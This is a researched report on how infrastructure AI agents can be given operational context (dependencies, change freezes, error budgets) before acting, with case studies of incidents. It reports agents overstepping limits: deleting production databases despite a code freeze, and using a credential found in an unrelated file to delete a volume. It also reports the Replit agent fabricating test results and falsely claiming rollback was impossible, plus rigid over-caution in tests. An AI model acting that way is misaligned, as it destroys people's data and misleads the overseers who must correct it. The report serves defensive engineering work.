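# Giving infrastructure agents awareness of operational context and blast radius

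## What an infrastructure agent needs to know before it acts

An infrastructure agent is an AI system that runs commands on live computing services. It pairs a large language model with tools that can restart a server, add capacity, change a configuration, roll back a release or delete a database. Operations staff and site reliability engineers (the people whose job is to keep a service running) have long done this work with scripts, each of which does one fixed thing. An agent chooses its own commands, which is difficult because a command that is harmless on one system, or on an ordinary day, can be ruinous on another system or during a sale.

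Operational context means the facts that separate such cases: how important a system is, what depends on it, whether changes are currently banned, and whether something is already broken. The blast radius of an action is the set of services, data and users it can harm. Work on making agents take account of both is new. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 sources and found 13 systems in which researchers had evaluated a language-model agent on operational work. Eight only read data. The other five could propose changes or make them within limits, but nobody had tested any of them through the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

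### The agent loop

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system runs. The model writes a command, a file edit or a call to another program. The software around the model, called the harness, carries it out and returns the output as text. The model reads the output and proposes the next step, and the loop repeats until the model ends its turn. The model has no direct access to the servers and works from its instructions, the conversation so far, and the output of its commands.

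Operators can set the harness to ask a person before every action, to allow edits that look low-risk without asking, or to run everything without asking. Ji and colleagues say that practice is moving towards the last setting. They cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts, which helps explain the shift. People who approve that often are probably not checking each command closely.

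Agents can run those commands with very broad access. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had root privileges, meaning unrestricted control of a machine. The agents also had the interfaces a human operator would use: a command shell, remote login to neighbouring machines, and, for some tasks, the hardware's power controls.

The command `systemctl restart postgresql`, which restarts a database, is identical on a test machine and on the machine that handles all of a company's payments. Ji and colleagues design their tests using an access-control model from the US standards agency NIST, in which a decision to allow a request requires four attributes: the subject who asks, the action, the object, and the environment. A command names the action and the object, and the harness can supply the subject because it is always the same agent, but nothing in the command describes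 the environment.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives a short proof that a rule that sees only a command's text cannot reliably decide whether to allow it when the right answer depends on the machine's state. In factory equipment, for example, "set machine speed to 100 RPM" is fine if a protective light beam is clear and forbidden if someone's arm is blocking it. Let *c* be the text of a command, and take two states of the machine, one in which *c* should be allowed and one in which it should be denied. A rule that sees only *c* must give the same answer in both states, so it is wrong in one. Randomizing does not help, because a rule that allows *c* with probability *q* is right with probability *q* in the first state and 1 − *q* in the second, so the expected number of right answers is still *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 out of two.

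The result is simple, and Taukoor and colleagues present it as an application of a known limit, but it holds for any model, however capable. A capable model can still detect that the deciding fact is missing and, if it has a suitable tool, look it up.

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how the risk of an action also depends on circumstances at Google. Draining a cell (taking it out of the load balancer so that traffic goes elsewhere) might be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak.

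### Terms for a live system

A service is a program that answers requests over a network, from users or from other services. Large companies run many of them. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6,000 services in 16,000 environments. An environment is a running copy of a service with a particular purpose. Production is the copy that real users depend on, and staging is a copy where engineers test a release first. Separating them doesn't protect users if an agent with a staging task can reach production, as reportedly happened at PocketOS in 2026.

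A service depends on the services it calls. A dependency graph maps these calls, and an arrow from A to B means that A calls B. Failures mostly spread in the opposite direction, from B to its callers and then to their callers. At Uber, many services passed failures from the services they called on to their own callers, and engineers there have since hardened more than 4,000 unsafe dependencies.

Service criticality ranks services by how much harm their failure does. Uber's ranks run from T0, for infrastructure and critical applications, to T5, for test versions and leftovers, with a separate class for non-production copies. Atlassian, whose software includes a component catalogue, also gives lower numbers to more critical components. The rank alone can mislead an agent, because more critical services may depend on less critical ones. Of the 62 trillion requests that Uber's services exchange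 in a week, 32 trillion go from a more critical tier to a less critical one. About 24 trillion of those go to non-production copies, which may receive test traffic or duplicates of real requests. In the other eight trillion or so, an important production service relies on one with a lower rank. An agent that restarts a T3 service because of its low rank may take down a T1 service with it.

An agent also needs to know how much failure a service can tolerate. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines the standard terms. A service-level indicator is a measured quantity, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service-level objective is a target for that quantity, and the error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. With an objective of 99.9% availability over 30 days, the budget is about 43 minutes of downtime. A five-minute restart uses about a ninth of that, which is tolerable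 early in the month but would exceed the budget after a 40-minute outage.

A change freeze is a period in which an organisation forbids changes to production, except for those on a short list. A maintenance window is a period set aside for disruptive work. ServiceNow is a widely used system of record for IT departments. Its documentation, *Configure schedules for Simplified Change Management*, gives the financial year-end as a typical freeze, which it calls a "blackout", and recurring patching as typical maintenance.

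Reversibility is how likely it is that someone can undo an action, and how quickly. It is distinct from blast radius, though often treated as part of it. Ji and colleagues, for instance, contrast a contained surface with a shared or production one, where mistakes both spread and cannot be undone. But an action with a tiny blast radius can be permanent, such as deleting a colleague's only copy of a test dataset, while sending all traffic to the wrong region for ten seconds affects everybody and is easy to reverse.

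It can also take a while to learn whether an action worked. Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 repair and deployment tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of checks on immediate function, 80.9% of checks on whether the repair lasted (through a restart, for example), and 38.9% of checks on cleanup. Each figure comes from a different set of checks, so the gaps between them don't measure how many repairs failed at each stage, but an agent that stops as soon as the service responds again is clearly stopping too early.

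### Where organisations record the context

No single record holds all of this, but ownership and declared dependencies usually live in a service catalogue. In Backstage, an open-source catalogue, each entry is a short text file. Its *Descriptor Format of Catalog Entities* requires every component to have a type, an owner and a lifecycle stage such as "production". The lists of what the component depends on and what depends on it are optional, so an empty list may mean that there are no such dependencies or that nobody recorded them. According to the same document, the owner field is for people to read, and automated processes should not use it to assign permissions.

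Request traces give a map of observed dependencies rather than declared ones. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains that each unit of work leaves a record called a span. All the spans from one user's request share a trace identifier, and each span except the root carries its parent's identifier. Linking the spans shows the path of the request, and many such paths together make a dependency graph. Sampling leaves gaps in this graph. Uber's *CRISP*, an engineering article on such traces, explains that the company traces only a fraction of requests because tracing them all would produce a prohibitive volume of data. A job that runs once a month could easily be missing from the graph.

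Change calendars record freezes and maintenance windows. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers calendars that are open by default, where an event blocks actions, and calendars that are closed by default. AWS (2021) named sales events and product launches as times to avoid configuration updates. However, a calendar entry may not stop a change. According to AWS's *Implement change controls for Automation*, automated procedures run without date or time limits until an administrator switches the calendar on. The calendar in Atlassian's *Set up a calendar to coordinate your changes* is a display for the people who approve changes.

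ServiceNow's *Create blackout and maintenance schedules in Change Management* describes the most thorough version of a change freeze, in which the software follows recorded relationships between systems. A freeze on a payment service therefore also applies to a change request for the database that supports it. However, the software only adds a warning to the request, and an agent running shell commands doesn't file a request, so it wouldn't see the warning.

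The incident tracker lists open outages, who is working on each and what they have tried. The on-call schedule shows who is responsible now, and Backstage suggests linking to it from the catalogue entry. Monitoring provides error budgets and current load. Much of the context an agent needs is in none of these systems. Bilal and colleagues point out that important context often appears in work orders, manuals, commit messages and handover notes. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a class of tasks in which the agent can discover a constraint only by inspecting the project it is working in.

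### The ledger database

Consider an online shop with four services and a database:

```
gateway  →  checkout  →  payments  →  ledger database
                         reports   →  ledger database
```

Customers reach the shop through the gateway. The gateway calls checkout, checkout calls payments, and payments writes each transaction to the ledger database, which the reports service also reads. It is the weekend of a sale, and production is under a change freeze. Payments has become slow. An agent asked to fix this finds many open connections to the ledger database and proposes restarting the database.

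The proposal makes some sense because restarts clear stuck connections, but a restart also closes the healthy ones. Payments can't record transactions, so checkout's calls to payments fail and the gateway shows errors to customers who are trying to buy. Reports stops too. The shop, which had only been slow, is now closed. When the database comes back, its memory cache is empty and the waiting requests arrive together, so for a while the shop is slower than it was before the restart. A careful human would check several things before restarting it.

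| Question | Where the answer is | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the production ledger? | Service catalogue, machine labels | The command looks the same in staging |
| Is the database the cause? | Monitoring, traces, recent deployments | A bad payments release or one heavy query from reports could produce the same slowness |
| What calls it? | Catalogue, traces | Payments and reports directly; checkout and the gateway through payments |
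| Does the freeze apply? | Change calendar | The freeze may cover the database beneath payments, and a restart may or may not count as a "change" |
| Is someone already working on it? | Incident tracker | An engineer may be halfway through moving traffic to a standby copy |
| How much downtime is left? | Error budget | A slow month may have used it up |
| What if it does not come back? | Runbook, backup and standby status | Nobody can undo a restart; they can only wait for it to finish |
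| Who can decide? | On-call schedule, owner field | An exception to the freeze needs a person with authority |

Google's checks on its own agents overlap heavily with this list. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a risk assessment that considers current deployments, error budget, active incidents and time of day. Google then checks that the action addresses an open incident, checks for other actions in progress, and does a dry run, which reports what a command would change without changing it.

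The careful human would also look for something smaller to do, such as stopping the heavy query. *SABER* similarly describes safe behaviour as choosing the least intrusive, reversible operation that fits, and asking or stopping if the remaining options are unsafe or unclear. But if the database has locked up completely and no payment is going through, waiting until Monday is more harmful than restarting it.

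### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the agent restarts the database and the sale collapses. The agent may have lacked a fact, for instance because nobody connected it to the change calendar. It may have had the fact and ignored it. Or it may have had incorrect information, because the catalogue listed payments as the only caller and the reports team had never registered. These failures need different repairs, and an investigator can tell them apart by reading the text that was in the model's context.

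The controller experiment by Taukoor and colleagues tested the effect of telling a model the machine's state. They wrote 15 pairs of cases and gave them to four small open models. The two cases in each pair had the same command but different machine states, which called for opposite answers. Without the state, no model reliably told the cases apart, even with the safety rules in its prompt. With the state, the models got both answers right in 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. Fifteen pairs are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that providing the state fixes some errors but not others.

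Checks outside the model can also lack the facts they need. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) presents 24 scenarios in which a cautious-looking action, such as logging a problem and waiting, had become dangerous. Three filters that saw only the proposed action caught none of them. A language-model judge that also saw the state of the system caught them all. Choi and Kwon treat that result as an upper bound because the judge had every cue the agent had.

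Choi and Kwon tested whether models act on facts they have been given. They gave 12 models multiple-choice dilemmas, then added a short update that reversed which choice was safe. Models that had chosen correctly before the update stuck to the old choice 32.4% of the time on average, compared with 15.1% on everyday common-sense questions. In a sample of written-out failures from 11 models, ten acknowledged the update every time but kept to the old action. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, also scored 0 of 15 in the controller test, where it refused nearly everything; a model that small may not be following the question. The errors were mostly on the side of rigid caution. An agent that reads about the freeze and still restarts the ledger would be making the opposite error, and this experiment does not measure how often that happens.

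Making a model more attentive to its input does not protect it from wrong facts. Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two machine states within each pair to see whether the models were using the values. The best model reversed both answers in 14 of 15 pairs. This is the desired behavior, but it also means that a stale or false value would have changed the model's answers just as reliably.

Engineers and researchers propose four kinds of remedy, which for the ledger database come out as follows.

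- Tell the agent more: put the freeze, the callers and the open incident in front of the model before it chooses a command, a practice known as context injection.
- Check rules outside the model: have a separate program compare each request with written operating rules, and block a restart that breaks the freeze.
- Estimate the damage of each action: work out from the dependency graph what a restart would harm, and let the size of that estimate decide whether it goes ahead, waits for a person or stops.
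- Limit what the agent can do whatever it knows: give it no means of restarting the production ledger, or only a narrow and reversible way of acting on it.

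## What went wrong in reported incidents

Most of what is publicly known about agents damaging live systems comes from people who lost data and wrote about it, and from the companies they blamed. The most detailed accounts involve Replit in July 2025, Amazon in December 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026, and several other cases from 2026 resemble them. None of the accounts includes a full log of the model's context, so readers must partly infer whether an agent lacked a fact, ignored it or had it wrong.

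### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build and run applications by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts. According to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days, and the application and its database both ran on Replit. The agent that wrote the code could therefore also reach the live data.

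Lemkin, a Replit user, told the company's AI agent to freeze the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes the instruction as a ban on changing any code without permission. The agent still deleted the production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent responded that it had run commands without authorization.

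The Replit agent also gave Lemkin false information. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry lists fabricated test results, fake data and a claim that nobody could roll the deletion back. Lemkin seems to have believed that claim, but The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback feature that reverses database changes along with everything else. Replit did recover the data. Its chief executive apologized, and the company introduced database separation and safer rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

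This is the best-known example of an agent acting against information that should have stopped it. Lemkin's posts complicate it a little. He wrote that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion, but also that he and Replit had rewritten core pages that same day. The freeze existed only as sentences in a long chat, so the agent had to work out from the chat when it applied, and nothing on the platform enforced it.

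More context would hardly have prevented the deletion, since Lemkin had already repeated the instruction. The deletion is therefore a reason to check rules outside the model, or to keep the agent away from production data altogether. The false claim about rollback is a different error, because the correct answer was in the documentation. An agent given that page might have pointed Lemkin to the right button.

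### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes in mid-December, and that a system used by customers then failed for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's account of the story, the sources were four people familiar with the matter, who said Kiro had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident.

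In a published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. An AWS spokesperson told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that the region was one of the company's two in mainland China. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false".

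The two accounts of the December incident are mostly compatible. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, and does not mention the deletion or deny that the engineers were using Kiro. Amazon told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The accounts differ on which part of the incident to call the cause. The role (the set of permissions the tool was working with) explains why a deletion was possible, but not the decision to delete. An engineer with the same excessive permissions might have made the same choice, or might have seen that customers were using the environment and made a smaller change.

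Deleting and recreating an environment is a normal way to repair one that nobody is using. Here the deletion was reversible in that the service came back, but customers in the region apparently waited 13 hours.

Without knowing what Kiro's instructions said about the environment, nobody outside Amazon can say whether Kiro lacked the information that customers depended on the environment or had it and failed to act on it. According to TechRadar, the newspaper's sources said that the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers but that their output did not go through the usual approval. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access. Both accounts therefore support tighter permissions and a check outside the model, whichever is right about the cause.

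The dispute continued in March over Amazon's retail website. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. According to CNBC's reporting, as summarized by Fortune (2026), internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting that was to discuss them. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The company said its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have". Amazon thereby admitted a problem with blast radius, which would be just as serious if a person had made the error.

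### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder described the loss of its database in a long post, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Its hosting company, Railway, gave its side a few days later in Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Put together, the two statements give this sequence for 24 April:

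1. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it met a credential that did not match.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do so, and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task.
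4. It sent Railway's programming interface a single `volumeDelete` request. The interface ran the request at once, with no confirmation step.
5. The volume held the production database. The volume-level backups disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old, and PocketOS restored it. On the Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

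On 27 April Crane announced that the data was back, and Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete. Crane had understood from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume destroys its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had cascaded and made the backups look unavailable in the interface. As a result, everyone at PocketOS wrongly believed for three days that the deletion was irreversible.

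Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains from the command line, and wrote that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. Crane also wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful and can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens did exist, including ones tied to a single project and environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. He conceded that the flow for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Railway's list of token types does include restriction by project and environment, which contradicts part of Crane's complaint. But it shows no ordinary token restricted by operation, such as one that can only edit domains, which is what Crane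 needed.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and that it had neither checked whether the environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. Futurism points out that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, and the explanation can be fluent but wrong, as the Replit agent's statement about rollback was.

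If the explanation is roughly right, the agent didn't know what the volume held and also ignored a rule never to guess. Crane presents the case chiefly as one of ignored rules. But the other rule the agent said it had broken prohibits destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history, and deleting a hosted volume is not a git command. A separate program that enforced that rule to the letter would have allowed the deletion.

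Crane concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that protection has to sit in the interfaces and tokens. Railway's main change is consistent with this. Its web dashboard had long held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, while its API erased them immediately. Both now wait 48 hours before erasing volumes or their backups, which limits what an agent can do but doesn't make it better informed.

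There is also some support for the other two views. Abdelwahab writes that agents have "no real sense of blast radius", and Railway offers instructions that teach an agent what an environment is and what to check before deploying. Crane complains that there was no warning that a named service was using the volume. Producing that warning would require a simple damage estimate, based on one recorded link from the volume to the service.

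### Test copies that led to live data

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the agent erased the database within ten minutes.

The command responsible was `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma manages the structure of databases, and this command compares two versions of a structure. It can do this by replaying the project's past changes in a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent supplied the address of the production database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied it and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of changes. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries, and two tables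 disappeared because the outdated set did not contain them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and reported it. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records.

The agent may not have recognized the address as production, or it may have recognized it but not known that Prisma empties a shadow database. The reports don't establish which fact it lacked, but telling it that fact might have prevented the data loss.

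A check outside the model could also have caught this mistake, and more easily than it could have caught a bad restart of the ledger database. The command included the address, so a program with a list of production addresses could have blocked it without any information about the state of the system. But whoever wrote the check would have had to think of applying it to "diff", which sounds like a command that only reads.

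Prisma responded by removing the shadow database in version 8 of its tool. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) calls such losses "tool failures." He explains that the shadow database gets no confirmation prompt because it exists to be wiped, and that Prisma's documentation could only warn people not to enter the same address twice. Madden is promoting version 8, but he is also describing a flaw in his own company's product, which makes his account easier to believe. Another reason he gives to distrust warnings is that when older tools refused to run a destructive command unattended, their error messages named the flag that would override the refusal. In one case he cites, an agent that got a warning about a database's structure went on to drop 87 tables in production, because a settings file pointed there.

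A September case had a similar mechanism, but it happened on one developer's Windows machine, so no service went down. The developer had asked Claude Code to test fixes in a copy of the working files and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that 614 folders in the copy were pointers to the originals. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. It was apparently trying to follow the instruction, but the copy wasn't separate from the originals. A rule such as "delete only inside the test folder" would also have failed, unless the program checking it followed the pointers first.

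In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the production infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a site with an online course platform. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written as alexeyondata, that an agent ran a destructive Terraform command while he was moving another website to AWS. Terraform is a tool that can create or destroy a whole set of servers and databases at once. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* adds that the agent had been trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake, and that AWS restored the data within 24 hours. The agent had supplied the relevant context itself. According to Tom's Hardware, it had advised Grigorev against putting the two sites on shared infrastructure, but he decided that separate setups weren't worth the trouble and cost.

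### What case reports cannot show

Retellings of these cases are unreliable, so the first-hand statements matter. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the PocketOS agent used an AWS key, which both Crane and Railway contradict. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", which was accurate for about three days. First-hand accounts are also slanted in how they assign blame. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, Amazon blamed its users, Prisma's author blamed tools, and Grigorev blamed himself in his title.

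No collection of cases shows how often agents cause damage, because nobody has published the total number of agent sessions on production systems. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for controlling AI systems, and its list is useful for finding incidents to look into. But 188 failures in a million sessions would be a far higher rate than 188 in ten billion. The September report is unusual in giving even a small count of successful tasks. The agent had finished ten similar tasks without trouble before the eleventh went wrong.

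Near misses are also absent from the public record. If an agent had deleted PocketOS's volume through the dashboard, Crane could have undone the deletion within 48 hours, and probably nobody would have written about it. The record over-represents cases with no safeguards and gives little evidence of how often safeguards work.

Comparing agent errors with human errors would require even more data. Hochstein (2026) gathered the public reports on nine large outages between 12 and 17 November 2026 in *Incidents in the news*. He could find no details of how the system had failed for three of them, at Anthropic, United and Marriott. At Workday, which runs payroll and staff systems for other companies, services at a disaster-recovery site unexpectedly wrote to production databases. The agent cases involved much the same confusion of environments, but Hochstein's summary doesn't mention an agent.

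Even if we knew the cause of every outage, we would need to know what share of production changes agents make to compare their risk with people's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents caused 5 of 100 outages. If they made 1% of the changes, each of their changes would be about five times as likely to cause an outage as a person's. If they made 20%, it would be about a fifth as likely.

The selection of cases also favours limits on access. An agent that cannot delete a database never appears in a report about a deleted database, and the reports leave out the repairs that agents with broad access completed successfully. Most of these incidents are deletions in which the agent acted on the wrong thing or had permissions it should not have had. None involves an agent that correctly identified a service, restarted it and brought down the services that depended on it, as in the ledger example.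 Such failures may be rarer, or an outage that ends after twenty minutes may be less likely to be reported.

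## The case for telling the agent more

An agent could restart the ledger database in good faith, with valid permissions and on the correct machine, and still shut down the shop. The command doesn't show that the payments service writes to that database or that a sale is on. The argument for context injection starts from the fact that an agent cannot weigh the harm of restarting a service without seeing what depends on it. The proof by Taukoor and colleagues implies that a more capable model has the same problem.

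No one can write all of the missing knowledge down as rules, either. A rule against restarts during a freeze is sensible until the ledger locks up and no payment goes through, when following the rule prolongs the outage. Someone can add an exception for that case, and later another for when the standby copy is down too, but people mostly learn which exceptions they need from incidents. Few people would have thought to forbid the Prisma command that emptied a production database in July 2026, but an agent that knew what the command would do would not have needed a rule.

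Some evidence suggests that agents' mistakes begin with missing information. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 656 simulated cases, 109 of them in engineering and infrastructure. For each case, they wrote a hidden list of the facts an agent must establish before it changes anything. A program then replayed each run and checked whether the agent had found those facts, about the right object, before it acted. In tasks that called for a single action, 37% to 67% of the agents' attempts came too early, depending on the model and harness. When agents did gather the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations of model and harness completed the task correctly at least 93% of the time, and the tenth did so 83% of the time. These completion rates may overstate the agents' reliability, because the cases in which they found everything may have been the easier ones.

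### Four ways to supply context

Operators can give an agent facts in four main ways, which differ in how current the facts are, how much text they add, and whether the agent has to decide to request them.

| Method | Freshness | Length | Must the agent think to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction file | As old as the last edit | The whole file, in every task | No |
| Retrieval of runbooks and past incidents | As old as the document | A few passages per search | Not if the harness runs the search |
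| Live query to a catalogue, calendar or monitor | As current as the record behind it | Only what the agent requests | Yes |
| Automatic summary before each action | Current when the agent acts | Short, if it covers only that action | No |

Standing instruction files are the simplest way to tell an agent more. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes the common ones, CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, as long-term memory that saves developers from explaining the same rules in every session. One of the paper's examples is only 21 lines long.

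Tests of context files for coding agents have been discouraging. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that the files made four agents slower and more expensive to run. Files written by developers raised the success rate slightly and files written by a language model lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no gain in correctness on three Python projects either, though it could not rule out a gain smaller than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

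Both experiments measured success at coding, where an agent can usually find what it needs by reading the code. It can't learn from the code that a particular volume holds the production database. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* also found that agents generally followed the instructions in the files, and recommends including only specific instructions that the code does not already supply. A note about the volume would meet that standard. So would a note about this weekend's freeze, but someone would have to remember to add it on Friday and remove it on Monday.

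Retrieval means searching a store of documents for passages that match the current problem and adding them to the model's input. Runbooks (written procedures for handling known problems) and records of past incidents are the usual material. The video company Kuaishou, which runs more than 200,000 services, uses retrieval in a diagnosis system that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KRCA*, tested on 300 real failures. At each step the system fetches the three stored entries with the highest score, where

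score = α × (match on service names) + β × (match on the names of abnormal metrics) + γ × e^(−λ × age).

The last term favours recent entries. For records of individual failures, the weights α, β and γ are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so a recent failure of the same service ranks high. For general lessons, such as "traffic saturation causes slow database queries", the weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, because a lesson can apply to a service that has never failed before.

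The system's first guess at the faulty service was right in 88% of the failures, compared with 81% without any memory of past incidents. When the researchers merged the memory into one pool and weighted the three terms equally, accuracy fell to 78%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poorly matched cases that misled the model. The gap between 78% and 81% is only nine failures, so it is weak evidence that bad retrieval is worse than none, but bad retrieval clearly eliminated the benefit of memory.

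Stored documents also go out of date. *AI in SRE: Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, a Google blog post by Malesevic and Heiser, describes agents that revise runbooks based on how people used them during incidents. Another system reviews past incidents and labels each with risk categories, which agents can consult before applying a fix.

Live queries avoid most of the staleness. The agent gets a tool for each record and calls it when it needs the information. Many such tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing a program's functions so that a model can call them. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), for example, one tool builds a map of the system from declared dependencies and the cluster's current state, and another returns the recent events, alerts, traces, metrics and configuration changes for any one component.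 An operator could make a service catalogue or a change calendar available in the same way.

The weakness of live queries is that an agent may never make them. *CivBench* (2026) had agents play the strategy game Civilization VI with a playbook that told them to check one signal every 20 turns, but they checked it only every 30 to 75 turns. In 20 of the games they lost, a check would have exposed the winning rival at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of those the agents did not check at all during the last 20 turns. Playing a game is very different from running a data centre, and the agents might have lost anyway. But a change calendar is similar to that signal because it is usually empty and matters a great deal on a few days of the year.

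Strong models seem to judge actions modestly better when they are given the relevant evidence than when they have to look for it, at least when the task makes clear that there is a decision to make. Lin and colleagues compared the two conditions on the same 99 scenarios, each with an action to allow, block or defer. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex each judged the action correctly 5.1 percentage points more often when they received the evidence. GLM-5.2 gained 13.1 points in its own harness. In a different harness it did worse with the evidence, but it also gave 23 answers in an invalid format, compared with one when it searched for the evidence itself.

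An automatic summary gives the agent context without it having to ask. When the agent proposes an action, the harness collects the relevant facts and shows them to the model before anything runs. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email and shopping. Whenever the main agent proposed an action that would change something, a second agent paused the action, searched the conversation for overlooked facts, and made read-only queries for missing ones. It then approved the action or sent it back with the conflicting evidence.

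With GPT-5-mini as the model, the share of completed tasks rose from 63.7% to 78.0%. Timing mattered a lot. Only telling the agent to survey the environment before starting gave 61.9%, slightly below the 63.7% baseline. The researchers explain that an early survey happens before anyone knows which action the agent will take, and its findings get buried under later steps. Telling the agent to inspect actual content instead of guessing gave 69.6%. The two instructions together gave 72.0%, so the second agent accounted for the last six points.

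However, the second agent could block writes as well as provide information, so it was partly a gate. It also added queries and model calls to every write. The gain was smaller for a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 88.1% to 92.3% on the same tasks, although it gained 10.8 points on a harder set.

### Why not show the agent everything?

Giving a model every record may make it less accurate, even though it can read far more text than a person. In a small test on 20 incidents in the Kuaishou study, a language model had to work out which abnormal metrics caused which others. It was right every time when there were few abnormal metrics, but its accuracy fell to around 30% as the number grew. Accuracy stayed above 60% when engineers first restricted which kinds of metric could cause which.

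An agent can also fail to use facts it has read. Jiang, Qian and colleagues found that in 11 of 30 failed runs in the simulated apps, the agent had never obtained the information it needed, while in 10 the information was already in its context. In text-based household tasks, the corresponding counts were 8 and 20. Google therefore limits its main incident agent to the minimum number of tokens (the units of text a model reads) at each step, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues.

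Another approach is to have a model condense the record. *AOI* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its compressor shortened operational context by 72.4% and kept 92.8% of the diagnostic information. That is a good rate for finding a fault, but a compressor that keeps only what helps diagnosis could reasonably drop a change freeze, since the freeze doesn't explain why the payments service is slow. It is therefore safer to give freezes and ownership fixed places in a summary than to let a model decide whether to include them.

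### Building the graph from traces

The most valuable part of such a summary is the list of what depends on the target, which can be drawn from request traces. A trace is made up of linked records called spans. A program has to find where a request crosses from one service to another to turn these spans into a map of services. The *Service Graph Connector*, an OpenTelemetry component, does this by looking for a parent span of kind "client", which records an outgoing request, with a child span of kind "server", which records the same request arriving at another service.

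A purchase at the online shop might leave these six spans:

```
span   parent   service     kind
a1     none     gateway     server
a2     a1       gateway     client
a3     a2       checkout    server
a4     a3       checkout    client
a5     a4       payments    server
a6     a5       payments    client   (database: ledger)
```

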